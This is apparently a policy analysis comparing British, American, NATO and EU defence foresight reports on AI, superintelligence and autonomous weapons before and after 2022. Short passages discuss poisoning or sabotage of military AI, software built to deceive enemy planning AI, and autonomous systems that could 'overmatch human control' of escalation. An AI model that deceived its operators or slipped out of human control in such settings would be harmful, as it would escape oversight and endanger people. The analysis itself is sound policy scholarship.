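None of the five stories mentions AI. They differ in who makes the rules for technology and who shares it, but not in what it can do. China could lead the world in setting AI standards in 2055 whether AI was a slightly better search engine or could run a war by itself, but those would be very different worlds. The "big questions" listed elsewhere in the report include whether computer chips would keep improving at the old rate, but not how capable AI would become.

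This affected FOEs 2040 as well. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the five pathways cover a range of "technological advancements", and based its conclusions on what they have in common. Unless the FOEs team added variation in its workshops, a conclusion that holds in all five has been tested against different kinds of politics but only one kind of AI. For example, the Ministry expects human and artificial intelligence together to outperform either one alone, and treats this as safe to plan on. That may well be true of AI as GST 7 describes it. But in chess, where a person working with a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help. The same might be true of a superintelligent planner.

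In October 2023 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios about AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, among other uncertainties, and in one of them AI is a disappointment.

### Superintelligence by 2040

The AI paragraph in FOEs 2040 is about 170 words long and gives no source for its 2040 date for superintelligence, and the document's four footnotes only explain terms. By 2025 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly predicting AGI within a few years, so 2040 was hardly an extreme date, but the Ministry doesn't say whether it considered these predictions.

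The Ministry of Defence describes a move from people approving a machine's decisions to people supervising them. It expects this to go further, to "human-starting-the-loop", if AI "verifiably outperforms humans", and thinks that in some circumstances people might drop out of the loop altogether. With a human starting the loop, a commander who wants drones to stop enemy vehicles crossing a river might give the order at dawn, and the drones would search, choose targets and attack until dusk.

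By the usual definition, this already leaves people out of the loop. The Ministry presumably wants to reserve "out of the loop" for machines that also decide when to begin, such as an air defence system that concludes on its own that a war has started. The distinction is useful because a person who starts the process at least chooses the place, time and purpose. But having a person start it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the situation at the river, including who is trying to cross, can change a great deal between dawn and dusk.

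In 2018 the Ministry wrote that policy, not technology, would decide whether lethal force needs a human in the loop. In the 2026 version, the machine's performance brings about the change, and governments differ mainly in how fast they adopt it. The paragraph describes armed forces in general, not British policy, but it treats the change as a likely result of progress, whereas the earlier report treated it as a choice.

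The word "verifiably" matters because some systems are much easier to test than others. An air defence system has a narrow task, so engineers can run it against thousands of simulated attacks and compare its record with that of a human crew. There is no similar way to test an AI that plans campaigns, because major wars are rare, each is different, and the enemy will change its behaviour once it knows what it is facing. The Ministry adds that opponents may manipulate or sabotage an AI, or poison its data, which means slipping false examples into the material it learns from. A system that passed every test could therefore become unreliable later.

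### Can it be both feasible and unlikely?

The Ministry of Defence calls superintelligence feasible by 2040 and, in the same document, lists it among developments with high impact and low probability. These judgements are consistent because something can be feasible but unlikely.

The entry in the list is also narrower than the earlier statement. For it to come true, superintelligence would have to exist, replace AGI and be "differentially adopted", which presumably means that some countries or armed forces would have it and others wouldn't. Somebody could reasonably think that a laboratory is fairly likely to build a superintelligence by 2040 but that armies are unlikely to be using it by then.

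A bigger problem is that AGI has no entry of its own in any of the Ministry's three lists, so a planner using them to decide what to prepare for would miss it. Superintelligence that "replaces" AGI must come after it, so AGI by 2040 is at least as probable as superintelligence, and most likely more so. Suppose there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 and, if it arrives, a one in four chance that superintelligence follows by the same date. Superintelligence then has a 10% chance, which fits the "low probability" label well enough. AGI is four times as likely, and would transform intelligence work, cyber operations and weapons research even if nothing more advanced ever came.

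These figures are invented, and the Ministry may also think AGI by 2040 is very unlikely. Or it may have taken AGI so much for granted that it didn't think to list it, as the phrase "further evolution" from AGI suggests. The text supports either interpretation, but they would justify very different budgets.

### Decisions in seconds

The Ministry of Defence expects decision cycles to fall from minutes to seconds because land, sea, air, space and cyber forces will all work from the same information. Such a speedup doesn't require AGI, or even very good AI, because much of the delay in a modern headquarters comes from people passing messages to each other.

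Suppose a drone spots an enemy gun. One officer takes a minute to confirm the sighting, another a minute to check that no friendly troops are nearby, and a third two minutes to choose a weapon and approve the attack. The cycle takes four minutes. Software then takes over everything except the approval and does it in five seconds, and the remaining officer needs 20 seconds to look at the result and agree. The officer now accounts for 80% of a 25-second cycle, so anyone asked to make the system faster will look at the officer first.

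Faster cycles also give the enemy something new to attack. The Ministry thinks surprise may depend less on hiding troops and more on deceiving sensors and exploiting "automated decision loops". If a battery always fires at anything that looks like a missile, an opponent can send cheap decoys until the battery runs out of ammunition. A human crew might become suspicious after the tenth decoy, but software might do so only if its developers had anticipated the tactic.

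The Ministry suggests that armed forces may use AI to detect, counter or deceive the other side's AI. One army could generate false radio traffic so that the enemy's planning software predicts an attack from the north. The enemy could train a program to recognise machine-made traffic, and the first army could then use a similar program to make its fakes more convincing. Neither side would know whose program was better until the attack.

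It is also hard to tell whether a person or a machine made a decision. When a patrol boat turns towards a foreign warship, the warship's crew can learn something about the captain's intentions if the captain ordered the turn, but not if navigation software turned the boat to avoid a fishing net. The Ministry warns that supply drones and civilian AI agents could produce activity that looks just like preparation for an attack. It also thinks that swarms, autonomous weapons and decision software together could "overmatch human control" over escalation before a war has begun. GST 7 had also warned of miscalculation, but attributed the risk more to rising defence budgets and a growing number of nuclear powers.

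Outside these passages, the 2026 document is fairly conservative. The Ministry expects the combined effect of new technologies to be "evolutionary", and thinks policy and regulation may make gradual adoption easier. It also expects some armies to return to obsolete equipment when they lose access to satellites and networks. The changes since GST 7 are therefore limited to a paragraph on AI, a line in a list and some remarks about speed and escalation, and the general picture of 2040 is broadly consistent with GST 7.

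### Ukraine or ChatGPT?

The war in Ukraine probably explains most of what the two documents say about mass. GST 7 makes this connection by referring to events since 2022. FOEs 2040 never mentions Ukraine by name, but the Ministry of Defence writes that "massed, inexpensive and often commercially available" equipment may counter the most advanced systems, and expects cheap jammers to spread. For example, if a drone costs £400 and only one in 20 gets through, it takes £8,000 worth of drones to destroy an armoured vehicle that costs £4 million.

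GST 6 had already described cheap swarms in 2018. The war in Ukraine added evidence that they worked, and shifted attention from the swarms to the factories that replace lost drones. Most of this needs little AI, and human pilots flew nearly all of the drones that provided the evidence in the first two years of the war.

The release of ChatGPT had a smaller effect on GST 7 than the timing would suggest. GST 7 mentions the program as a tool for finding information, writing reports and doing business. Its concerns about fake videos and biased algorithms rest largely on older sources, and the phrase "fog and friction" is footnoted to a 2020 article. Apart from the few sentences on generative AI, most of the AI passage could have appeared in 2021.

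The influence of recent AI is much easier to see in FOEs 2040. Its ideas about superintelligence and AI agents almost certainly come from the progress of general-purpose AI after 2022, since nothing on the Ukrainian battlefield suggested superintelligence and civilian AI agents barely existed when the war began. GST 7 treats such systems as important in war mainly because they can mislead people, whereas FOEs 2040 says they may take over some of the decisions.

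Jamming in Ukraine made autonomous weapons more attractive, and better AI made them more plausible. The Ministry expects that by 2040 uncrewed systems will do much more than reconnaissance and individual strikes, and may become the main means of winning local superiority.

### Did any of this reach policy?

GST 7 could in principle have influenced two major reviews, the Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023 and the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. FOEs 2040 was published too late to influence either.

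The seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends (GST 7) says that its emerging findings contributed to the Integrated Review Refresh. The Refresh appeared 18 months before GST 7 and less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Anything the team passed on about AI must have rested almost entirely on research done before that release, so ministers can hardly have learned about generative AI from this edition.

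The evidence linking GST 7 to the defence review is a statement of intent. When the Ministry of Defence published GST 7, it said the report "will be an important body of evidence" for the review, which the new government had announced that July. The reviewers had about nine months left to read it. George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led the review with two other people from outside the Ministry, and they had many other sources.

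GST 7 and the review share some ideas, such as the importance of industry and drones, but anybody who had followed the war in Ukraine would have had the same ideas. The review also called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, a decision about the next two years that did not depend on predictions about 2055. To show that GST 7 made a difference, one would have to find a decision that would have been different without it. If one exists, it may be in the follow-up studies to GST 7, some of which the team expected to be classified.

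The 2025 review clearly had some influence on FOEs 2040. In the foreword, Air Vice-Marshal Mark Ridgway quotes the review on the threats facing the UK and takes up its call for the whole of society to prepare. Any effects of FOEs 2040 itself should appear in later decisions about equipment. The Ministry of Defence doesn't say whether it has chosen to write a contingency plan for superintelligence or to accept the risk of having none.

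## What happened to American long-range assessment after 2022?

The National Intelligence Council drafted a new edition of *Global Trends* for 2025, but in August of that year the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, rejected the draft and abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series. The last public edition is from March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release. American officials have published other assessments of future war since then, but the intelligence agencies' main one covers only about the next year, and the longer-range ones come from individual branches of the armed forces or from students.

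### Why did the government cancel the 2025 edition?

The decision was part of a much larger reorganisation. The NIC belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. According to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff*, ODNI had nearly 1,850 employees. The Strategic Futures Group, a small part of ODNI, began in 2005 as the NIC's Long Range Analysis Unit, according to a biography of the unit's first director, Mathew Burrows, by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

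ODNI's *Fact Sheet* justifies the reorganisation by saying that the group had neglected its purpose and that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

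ODNI also gave more general reasons for the cuts, saying it had become bloated over 20 years and that the whole reorganisation would save at least $700 million a year. It told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to work on near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". Republicans in Congress welcomed the changes. ODNI's *ICYMI*, a collection of supportive statements, quotes Representative Pat Fallon of Texas, who argued that the office's growth had made it worse at defending Americans against present and future threats.

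Some former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation. They said the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without it.

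Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst who served on the NIC, attacked the decision in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He thought few other products of the intelligence agencies were as detached from current policy debates as the report, partly because it looks 15 to 20 years ahead and partly because it identifies problems and leaves the solutions to others.

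Nobody outside the government can tell whether the draft broke analytic standards without reading it. Gabbard's team published no passage from it and didn't say which standard it allegedly broke. The 2015 directive on analytic standards requires analysts to be independent of political considerations, which rules out both slanting findings against President Trump and changing them to suit his priorities. The draft's conflict with those priorities is therefore not evidence of bad analysis.

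The critics' case has gaps too. Pillar argued from the earlier editions, which can't show that this one was equally detached. Sullivan had worked for the administration under which the NIC did most of the drafting. Still, the explanation about climate change is plausible. *Global Trends 2040* had treated the environment as one of four structural forces. A successor that did the same would have clashed with the new administration's policy however careful its analysis, so both sides could be describing the same passages.

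The timing of the series made such a clash more likely. The NIC had delivered an edition to each incoming or returning administration since 1997, according to *National Intelligence Council Releases Global Trends Report* (2021). To have one ready in time, its staff must do most of the work under the previous president. They researched *Global Trends 2040* largely during Trump's first term and published it under Biden without much trouble, but in 2025 the new director trusted the NIC much less.

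The NIC and Gabbard had already fallen out over Venezuela that spring. President Trump had claimed that the Venezuelan government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua, but the NIC concluded that it didn't. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Gabbard's chief of staff had asked for "some rewriting" of the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. Gabbard then fired two of the NIC's leaders, including Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had run the Strategic Futures Group when it wrote *Global Trends 2040*. PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. ODNI's explanation, in the August fact sheet, was that the NIC's former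 leaders had leaked classified information to reporters.

### What did the draft say about AI?

The draft's treatment of AI is not public. ODNI didn't mention AI when it gave its reasons, and the former officials talked about climate change.

The schedule is only a weak clue to how current the draft was on AI. If the NIC worked on it in 2023 and 2024, it had already seen ChatGPT and several stronger models, while *Global Trends 2040* came out before any of them. But the British team finished GST 7 in the same period and still relied mostly on older sources about AI.

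### Has anything replaced it?

*Global Trends 2040* is still the newest edition on the National Intelligence Council's public list. As of early December 2026, ODNI does not appear to have announced a successor.

Straight Arrow News points out that a future administration would have to install a new team and compile a great deal of data before it could revive the series. The NIC spent about three years on the 2021 edition. If a new president ordered a new edition in January 2029 and it took as long, it would come out in 2032, eleven years after the last.

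ODNI has also had little stability in which to start such a project. In June 2026 an acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 more people in less than a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). By October the director was Jay Clayton, who then also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton is unusually well placed to commission a long-range study of AI, but the analysts writing it, who are supposed to be independent, would be in the awkward position of assessing the results of their own director's policies.

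### Did policymakers use Global Trends?

It is easier to show that presidents' staff received *Global Trends* than that they used it. One of the clearer examples of use comes from inside the intelligence agencies. The *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review* (2009), a planning exercise that looked ahead to 2025, drew heavily on the 2008 edition of *Global Trends* for several scenarios, then considered what missions each might require of the agencies and what capabilities they would need. The results were meant to help shape the next National Intelligence Strategy.

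This is how foresight is supposed to work. An agency might find, for example, that it needs more Chinese speakers in every scenario and more Arabic speakers in only one, and recruit accordingly. But the exercise only shows intelligence officials using an intelligence report. It doesn't show that a president or a defence secretary changed a decision because of it.

There is also evidence that officials neglected *Global Trends*. In 2021 a former drafter of the annual threat assessment, writing for the Atlantic Council, wished that somebody had heeded the series' warnings about China "a decade or more ago". If officials largely ignored those warnings, cancelling the series may have made less difference to policy than its defenders fear. But the series was also valuable to outsiders, who could read what American analysts expected and later check whether they were right, whether or not any president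 had read it.

### What remains: the Annual Threat Assessment

The main public assessment from the US intelligence agencies is now ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the NIC prepared with the rest of the agencies. ODNI released it on 18 March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The assessment survived partly because a law requires it every year, whereas *Global Trends* seems to have been produced by custom.

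The 2026 assessment has a section on AI in its chapter on technological challenges. ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says that armed forces have used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It says AI could also help design weapons, affect cyber attack and defence, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. It considers China the most capable competitor and says that China wants to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030.

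ODNI says that people must keep control of the machines and of how others use them, and that the risks of autonomy need "careful human engineering" before these applications are widely used. It doesn't say whether control means having a person in the loop, on the loop, or involved only at the start. The AI section doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

The chapter on military threats is mostly about lessons from Ukraine:

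- Remotely operated and autonomous weapons have shortened the time it takes to adapt, with each side devising new measures and countermeasures within weeks.
- In a long and intense war, factories can't keep replacing expensive weapons, while cheap ones can make up in numbers for what they lack in sophistication.
- Many armed forces will be able to watch and target an enemy in real time by combining drones with commercial satellite images and AI.

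ODNI seems undecided about how much this changes warfare. It writes in the AI section that the use of AI in targeting marks "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", and three pages later that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The statements are compatible if "nature" means only how armies currently fight, and not what Clausewitz thought constant in every war, but ODNI does not say which it meant.

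The assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year". That is useful to an official deciding which bases need more jammers, but much less so to one choosing a ship that will still be in service in the 2050s. ODNI does look further ahead on some subjects, projecting, for example, that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI section has no such projection, and its only date is China's goal for 2030. Nobody can measure AI capability as well as analysts can estimate missile numbers from factories and test flights, but a range of possible outcomes would still have helped.

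Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares ODNI's assessments from 2024 to 2026. In 2024 ODNI described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and worried about new chemical weapons, fake content and surveillance. In 2025 it focused more on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. In 2026 AI was much more prominent, but the concern about disinformation had almost disappeared. Defense One connects this omission with the Trump administration's wider campaign against efforts to police misinformation. The danger remained, so changes in these reports can reflect what an administration wants to discuss as well as what its analysts have learned.

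Another weakness of the format, according to the former drafter who wrote for the Atlantic Council, is that it is a "laundry list" of threats with little room to explore how one makes another worse. For example, AI might make submarines easier to find, which might lead a nuclear power to put its missiles on higher alert. A list would put the first development under AI and the second under nuclear weapons, and the link between them could easily be left out. *Global Trends* had the space to follow such links, though it missed some too.

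### Longer-range studies from the armed forces

The armed services have published longer-range studies of their own since 2022. Around the end of 2024, the Army looked ten years ahead in *The Operational Environment 2024-2034*, and the Air Force looked about 25 years ahead in *The Department of the Air Force in 2050*. Each mainly concerns what its own service will face and need.

Two studies by students at the US Army War College carry much less authority, but they put odds on their expectations, which the NIC did not do in 2021. In Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, five officers judged it "highly likely", which they defined as 71 to 85%, that the integration of people and machines would fundamentally reshape the character of warfare between 2030 and 2040. (DOTMLPF-P stands for the eight headings under which American forces plan changes, from doctrine and organisation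 to facilities and policy.)

The officers did the work between October 2023 and May 2024 as part of a master's degree, to answer a question from General James Rainey, head of Army Futures Command. They interviewed specialists, read academic papers and other public sources, and used the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas separately before the group discusses and ranks them. They also used AI tools, including ChatGPT, and checked the answers. They rated their confidence in the findings as moderate, and a disclaimer says the views are their own and not necessarily the Army's.

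Some of their findings resemble British ideas. They expected commanders to direct machines through "tactical playbooks", as a quarterback calls a play for the team to carry out. This is close to the human-starting-the-loop idea in FOEs 2040, published two years later. They also thought it virtually certain that soldiers would form strong bonds with their machines, and unlikely that AI would have full ethical judgement and empathy by 2040.

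There are good reasons not to rely on the 71 to 85% figure. The team didn't calculate it, but chose the words "highly likely" from a published list that assigns that range to them. Rainey had asked how the integration of people and machines would "likely evolve the character of warfighting" and require changes, so the question already contained most of the answer. It is also unclear what would count as a fundamental reshaping. An army in 2040 might use AI in every headquarters while its infantry still fought from trenches, and two readers could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

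The evidence is also uneven. The team considered it almost certain that by 2040 soldiers would train through microlearning (short lessons on narrow topics). In support, it cited a newspaper report that 47% of companies were expected to use the technique by the end of 2024. This forecast about office training is fairly weak evidence of how armies will train sixteen years later.

In an earlier report, *Techno Warfare 2035*, Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues (2023) estimated a 46 to 55% chance that nobody would achieve AGI before 2040. Their research ran from October 2022 to May 2023, and ChatGPT came out soon after they began. They thought that a move from narrow AI to AGI or superintelligence would probably be the key technological step before a military revolution. The British Ministry of Defence gave no odds on AGI in *FOEs 2040*.

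Carlson and colleagues also expected some weapons to operate with humans out of the loop. They argued that once one country's forces did this, its competitors might have to follow, because people react much more slowly than machines. They thought wars of attrition were almost certain between countries that both had the new technology, and that quick victories, such as Azerbaijan's in 2020, were more likely where only one side had it.

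But the same team gave odds of 71 to 85% that gene-edited, technologically enhanced soldiers would revolutionise small special operations units by 2035. It also imagined commanders whose brains were linked to quantum computers. The odds on gene editing look far too high, since anyone who will be an adult soldier in 2035 has already been born, and nobody had shown that editing adults' genes could produce such abilities. The team may have been too optimistic about other technologies as well, so its even odds on AGI are better evidence that officers took the possibility seriously than that their estimate was good.

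### The missing comparison

Tracing how a government's expectations changed after 2022 requires documents from before and after that year with similar authors, purposes and time horizons. Britain has such a pair in GST 6 and GST 7, but the American documents discussed here include no comparable pair with a long horizon.

| Document | Published | Looks to | Comparable document from the other side of 2022 |
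|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040* | 2021 | 2040 | Drafted, but never published |
| *Techno Warfare 2035* | 2023 | 2035 | None by the same team |
| *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* | 2024 | 2040 | None by the same team |
| *Annual Threat Assessment* | 2026 | Mainly the next year | Yes, but with the same short horizon |

The 2025 edition could have moved the NIC's 2040 date for autonomous weapons earlier, kept it, or dropped it because such weapons were already in use. It could have given AGI its own scenario or just another line in a chart. Outsiders would have learned something different from each choice about how American analysts had responded to Ukraine and to ChatGPT, and none can be ruled out. The threat assessments are no substitute. ODNI writes more about AI in 2026 than in 2024, but it is mostly describing what armies have started to do, which it may have expected all along.

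The government may well have updated its views in private. ODNI says in the 2026 assessment that the NIC is ready to give policymakers more information in a classified setting. Nothing prevents the NIC from looking 20 years ahead there, but outsiders can't check the result.

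## Do NATO and European Union reports show the same shift?

NATO and European Union reports show the same shift only in part. NATO's scientists wrote in 2020 that AGI was unlikely within 20 years. In 2023 they pushed back the date by which they expected advanced AI to mature. By 2025 they had stopped saying that AGI was unlikely within 20 years, but their report that year contains nothing like the statement in FOEs 2040 that superintelligence is feasible by 2040.

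NATO's Science & Technology Organization (STO) coordinates defence research among the allies. It published 20-year assessments in March 2020, March 2023 and April 2025, so NATO, unlike the United States, has public long-range reports by one body from before and after 2022. Like the American and British reports, NATO's carry a notice that they aren't official policy.

The NATO reports are only a partly independent check on the British ones. The STO thanks the UK's defence laboratory in its 2025 report, and the Ministry of Defence thanks a NATO command in FOEs 2040. The STO's 2020 edition quotes General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired British commander who later helped write the UK's 2025 defence review.

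### How NATO grades a technology

In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) gave each technology a readiness level, a likely impact and a "horizon", the year by which they expected it to be fully mature. The readiness scale comes from NASA and runs from 1, when scientists have observed a basic principle, to 9, when a finished system has worked successfully in real missions.

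For software that lets a drone recognise tanks, a demonstration on stored photographs might count as level 3. A prototype that works on a test range, with smoke and camouflage, would be at about level 6. Level 9 requires a finished product that has found tanks in real operations. Armies often use prototypes in war, so a technology with a horizon of 2030 may be used before then.

"Revolutionary" on the impact scale is less dramatic than it sounds. It means an improvement of more than 100% in some quality such as speed, range or accuracy, or the ability to do something that used to be impractical. A radar with slightly more than twice the range would qualify. Reding and Eaton called the scale "somewhat subjective and imprecise".

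A general trends report such as GST 7 has no equivalent of these grades. Wilton Park, a British Foreign Office conference centre, says the scientist's job is to give a best estimate of when each capability will mature. GST 7 instead weighs AI against ageing, climate change, debt and other trends that might affect defence by 2055.

### Three editions compared

| | 2020–2040 | 2023–2043 | 2025–2045 |
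|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One of eight technologies | One of ten technologies | Shares one of six trends with quantum technology |
| More advanced AI | Level 4, mature by 2030 | Level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later | No level or date |
| Applied AI | Level 6, mature by 2030 | Level 5–6, mature by 2025–2030 | No level or date |
| People and AI working as one system | Level 4, mature by 2035 | Level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later | No level or date |
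| Expert input | Workshops, technology reviews, national research programmes | The same, plus a survey and a war game | Several surveys, two workshops, AI tools |
| AGI | Unlikely within 20 years | A card for discussion | "If" it is developed |

None of these lists ranks AI above everything else. The 2020 edition described data as the enabling technology for all the others, though it also reported that AI had been identified as the biggest technological challenge facing the allies. AI comes first among the ten technologies in the 2023 edition because the list is alphabetical. The 2025 edition, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, forecasts that AI and quantum technology will become the fiercest areas of competition, but that synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, will drive the next technological revolution.

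The 2025 edition, which NATO released on 9 April, is a different kind of document from its predecessors. It groups technologies into six broad trends, such as declining public trust and the unequal distribution of resources. The STO's experts rated each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimated when it would reach "full maturity". The maturity estimate is hard to interpret for the trend called "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority", since a race doesn't mature. That trend also combines two technologies that the STO describes as being at very different stages.

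The text cites an estimate that reliable quantum computing will be available by 2029, but gives no such date for AI. A second volume, with recommendations on equipment for future wars, is classified and may contain the missing grades.

### Why did advanced AI move further away?

In *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) expected "advanced AI" to mature in 2035 or later. The nearest category in the 2020 edition, "advanced algorithms", had a horizon of 2030. The expected date had apparently slipped by at least five years, despite three years of rapid progress.

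The timing of the survey probably explains some of this, because it closed about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The STO sent a questionnaire to its network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, and collected answers from early September to the beginning of November 2022. About 400 people (8%) replied, and each rated only the technologies they knew or cared about, so the number who rated AI must have been smaller.

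NATO launched its report (NATO, 2023) on 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. At the launch, the alliance's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoană, spoke of technologies developing "at a dizzying pace". There had been some time to update the text. Many of the illustrations were made with an image generator released in December 2022, and the chapter on robots cites a January 2023 news story about Ukrainian drones. But the AI chapter doesn't mention ChatGPT. It uses Siri and Alexa as comparisons for the virtual assistants that soldiers might one day use, in almost the same words as the 2020 edition.

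A change of definition may matter even more. The readiness level of the more advanced kind of AI fell from 4 to between 3 and 4. Technologies seldom become less ready in three years, so it is more likely that the two editions graded different things. The 2023 chapter describes the newest wave of AI research as heading towards general intelligence, which is a much harder goal than a better algorithm.

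The horizon for any category of "advanced" AI can keep moving into the future even while AI improves quickly. Once a technique works well enough to use, people start calling it an application, so the advanced category always contains whatever is still unfinished. The horizon for applied AI, which is less open to this problem, moved slightly closer, from 2030 to between 2025 and 2030.

The method also changed. Reding and Eaton combined workshops, earlier studies and the STO's own technology reviews, while the 2023 dates come from the survey. So comparing the two sets of dates can't show that any group of experts changed its mind.

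Both editions also expressed concern that progress might stall. The 2020 edition, published two months before OpenAI published GPT-3, reported "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau". The 2023 edition suggested that the gap between what people wanted from AI and what its methods could deliver might lead to another "AI winter", a period of disappointment and slow growth, in five to ten years.

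One forecast hardly changed between 2020 and 2023. Reding and Eaton (2020) wrote that AI and four other technologies were either already disrupting military capabilities or would have a significant impact within five to ten years. *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Lindley-French, 2023) quotes a nearly identical sentence from the 2023 edition. The five-to-ten-year period had moved from 2025–2030 to 2028–2033. Because the sentence also allows for disruption that is "already ongoing", it could be repeated in every future edition without being wrong.

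### From "unlikely" to "if"

Reding and Eaton were firmest about AGI, which they thought unlikely by 2040. They called it a significant and "potentially impossible" challenge after more than 60 years of research, and perhaps a "chimeric goal".

AGI appears in the 2023 edition mainly on a "conjecture card", a short description of an imagined future for use in war games or discussions. The card reads: "General AI has been achieved, with AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity." Under this report's definitions, that is superintelligence. The card gives no date or probability. Another card in the same chapter describes soldiers with AI linked directly to their brains. Separately, one of the STO's expert panels named "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" as an emerging technology, without further explanation.

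The NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2025 report has one sentence on AGI. After predicting that generative AI will transform scientific research, the organization adds that if AGI is developed, "its effects will be even more revolutionary". It doesn't discuss what AGI would mean for war.

The change from "unlikely" to "if" could mean that NATO's scientists had become less sure of their earlier judgement, which would have been reasonable by 2025. It could also result from the new format, which has no place for a verdict on each technology. Either way, readers cannot tell from the 2025 report whether the 2020 verdict still stood.

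### What did they expect of AI in war?

NATO's scientists wrote about war at machine speed well before 2022. Reding and Eaton expected AI to speed up decisions so much that people would need new ways of working with machines. In cyber defence, they wrote, software would have to detect and answer an attack long before a person could understand what was happening. They also foresaw a contest between networks of sensors, weapons and software, with each side's algorithms adapting to beat the other's. The passages on speed in FOEs 2040 are therefore less new than a comparison with GST 7 suggests.

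They were more cautious about autonomy. They put autonomous systems at readiness level 6 and expected them to mature by 2025, but also wrote that full autonomy would take longer than people anticipated. In the near term, they thought it practical only for simple tasks, such as a helicopter flying part of a supply run by itself. In the 2023 edition, Reding and colleagues still regarded full autonomy as a possible long-term goal and expected partly autonomous machines to matter more in the short and medium term.

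Both editions warn that an enemy with fewer legal and ethical limits might use AI at every step of an attack, from finding the target to destroying it, either to act faster or because it had lost contact with its forces.

By 2025 the STO was describing much of this as happening now. It said that the use of AI had surged within the past year and that AI already gave commanders decision support in real time. It warned that relying too heavily on AI could have major unintended effects on escalation. Citing an article about the views of Chinese scholars, it also reported experts' doubts that the usual crisis communication channels could cope. A hotline between two presidents, for example, is of little use if their software exchanges fire before they can speak.

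The STO also wrote that allied armed forces require people to be "in the loop" because the technology is imperfect. This overstates the rule, since American policy at the time required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a person's approval of each shot. Ships' automatic missile defences can fire without that approval. FOEs 2040 is more candid in describing a shrinking human role.

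NATO does share the British change of view about mass. In 2025 the STO reported the argument that enough simple equipment can sometimes do the job of advanced equipment, with the example of Replicator, an American programme to buy thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which is responsible for the alliance's future planning, drew similar lessons from Ukraine in its account of a 2025 foresight conference. It stressed the rapid spread of drones and counter-drone weapons, and the need to rebuild forces during a war. The conference also covered war games, red-teaming and science fiction as ways of thinking about the future.

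### General foresight at NATO and in the EU

NATO's counterpart to GST is Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), which looks ahead to 2043 and updates a 2017 edition. Its purpose is partly diplomatic, to give members a shared starting point because their ideas about the future "do not align by default". It assumes that NATO's competitors will keep their present attitudes.

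That is a big assumption for a 20-year study. In 2003, twenty years before this edition, NATO and Russia had just set up a joint council and were discussing cooperation on missile defence. But more than 30 member governments would struggle to agree on a document that described several possible futures for Russia, and a baseline they all accept may be more useful to planners than a bolder one that half of them reject.

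NATO Allied Command Transformation divided the work much as the British do. Its foresight analysis covers the wider world, while a companion report, *Future Operating Environment 2024*, was to assess the battlefield and how war is changing, and to support classified studies of opponents' strategies and weapons. The foresight analysis was therefore never the main place for a judgement about AI in combat.

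The European Union's closest equivalents to *Global Trends* come from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a joint project of the EU's institutions. It published *Global Trends to 2030* in 2019 and *Choosing Europe's Future*, which looks to 2040, in 2024. Both came out in European Parliament election years, when the EU's institutions get new leaders, much as the NIC timed its reports for new presidents. Neither was written to guide the design of armed forces.

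The European Defence Agency helps EU member states plan and buy equipment together. Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency report predicts multi-domain operations, new tech and robots* (2023) summarises the agency's view of war beyond 2040. The agency expected forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to be closely connected, and it stressed "cognitive superiority", roughly the ability to understand a situation better than the enemy. The findings were meant to feed into the list of priorities that EU defence ministers received in November 2023. The report is too early to show whether EU planners later became more interested in superintelligence, as the British did.

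### Does the purpose of a report explain its dates?

Whether a report gives dates depends a good deal on its purpose. NATO's scientists graded technologies one by one in 2020 and 2023, so they had to give a year for each. Their 2025 report covered broad trends instead and gave no years for AI.

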